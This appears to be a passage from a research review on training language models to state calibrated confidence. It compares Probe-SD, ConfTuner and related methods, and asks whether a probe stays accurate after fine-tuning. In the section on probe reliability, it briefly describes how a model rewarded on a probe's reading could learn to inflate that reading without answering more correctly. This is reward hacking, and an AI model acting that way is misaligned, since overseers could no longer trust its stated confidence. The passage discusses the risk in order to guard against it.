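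Training can also keep the confidence stated within a response consistent. In Xi and colleagues' comparison, about 22% of responses stated a confidence both in the reasoning and at the end. The two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of these responses with *ConfTuner*, but in only 0.1% with Probe-SD. The coherence check covered the wording of the training data, but this test compared only numbers, so it doesn't show whether the trained model's words also match its numbers.

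Other methods train the wording directly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) adds hedges to a model's own sampled answers according to how much the answers vary, then fine-tunes the model on the result. The target resembles the one Ji and colleagues used for steering, but the model needs no intervention when it answers. *Rewarding Doubt* uses reinforcement learning with a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence, and reports better calibration on unseen tasks. The reward is based on the model's stated confidence, so the method doesn't need a probe.

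Reporting a probe's estimate leaves the model's answers unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can change the answers as well as the confidence. Gemma 3 4B, for example, lost 7.5 points of accuracy on trivia after fine-tuning. Steering's main advantage over training is that researchers can adjust it or switch it off without producing a new model. Probes share this advantage because researchers can refit them without changing the model.

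### Whether training makes the probe less reliable

A probe may stop working on a model once the model has learned from the probe's output. For example, if researchers used the probe's reading as a reward during reinforcement learning, the model could learn to raise the reading without giving more correct answers. Probe-SD limits this risk because the probe scores the responses before training starts. The model then learns to write those scores, and it gets no reward for producing hidden states that the probe scores highly.

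Fine-tuning may still shift the hidden states enough to make an old probe inaccurate. Xi and colleagues scored only the original model's answers with their fixed probe, so their comparison doesn't test this. They did find that a much smaller change, sampling answers at a higher temperature, can matter. The existing probe still worked as well as a refitted one for Qwen3-14B, but for Ministral-3-8B its ECE was 0.100, compared with 0.054 for a refitted one. However, the neuron classifiers that Gao and colleagues fitted to instruction-tuned models also separated true from false answers in the base models, so part of such a signal can survive a lot of training.

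A direct test would apply the old probe and a newly fitted one to the trained model's answers, with fresh correctness labels. If only the old probe did badly, the hidden states would still contain the information about correctness, but in a different form. If both did badly, training would have made that information harder to read. Researchers who train a model repeatedly would need to run this test after each round, because an outdated probe's errors could be trained into the next model's stated confidence.
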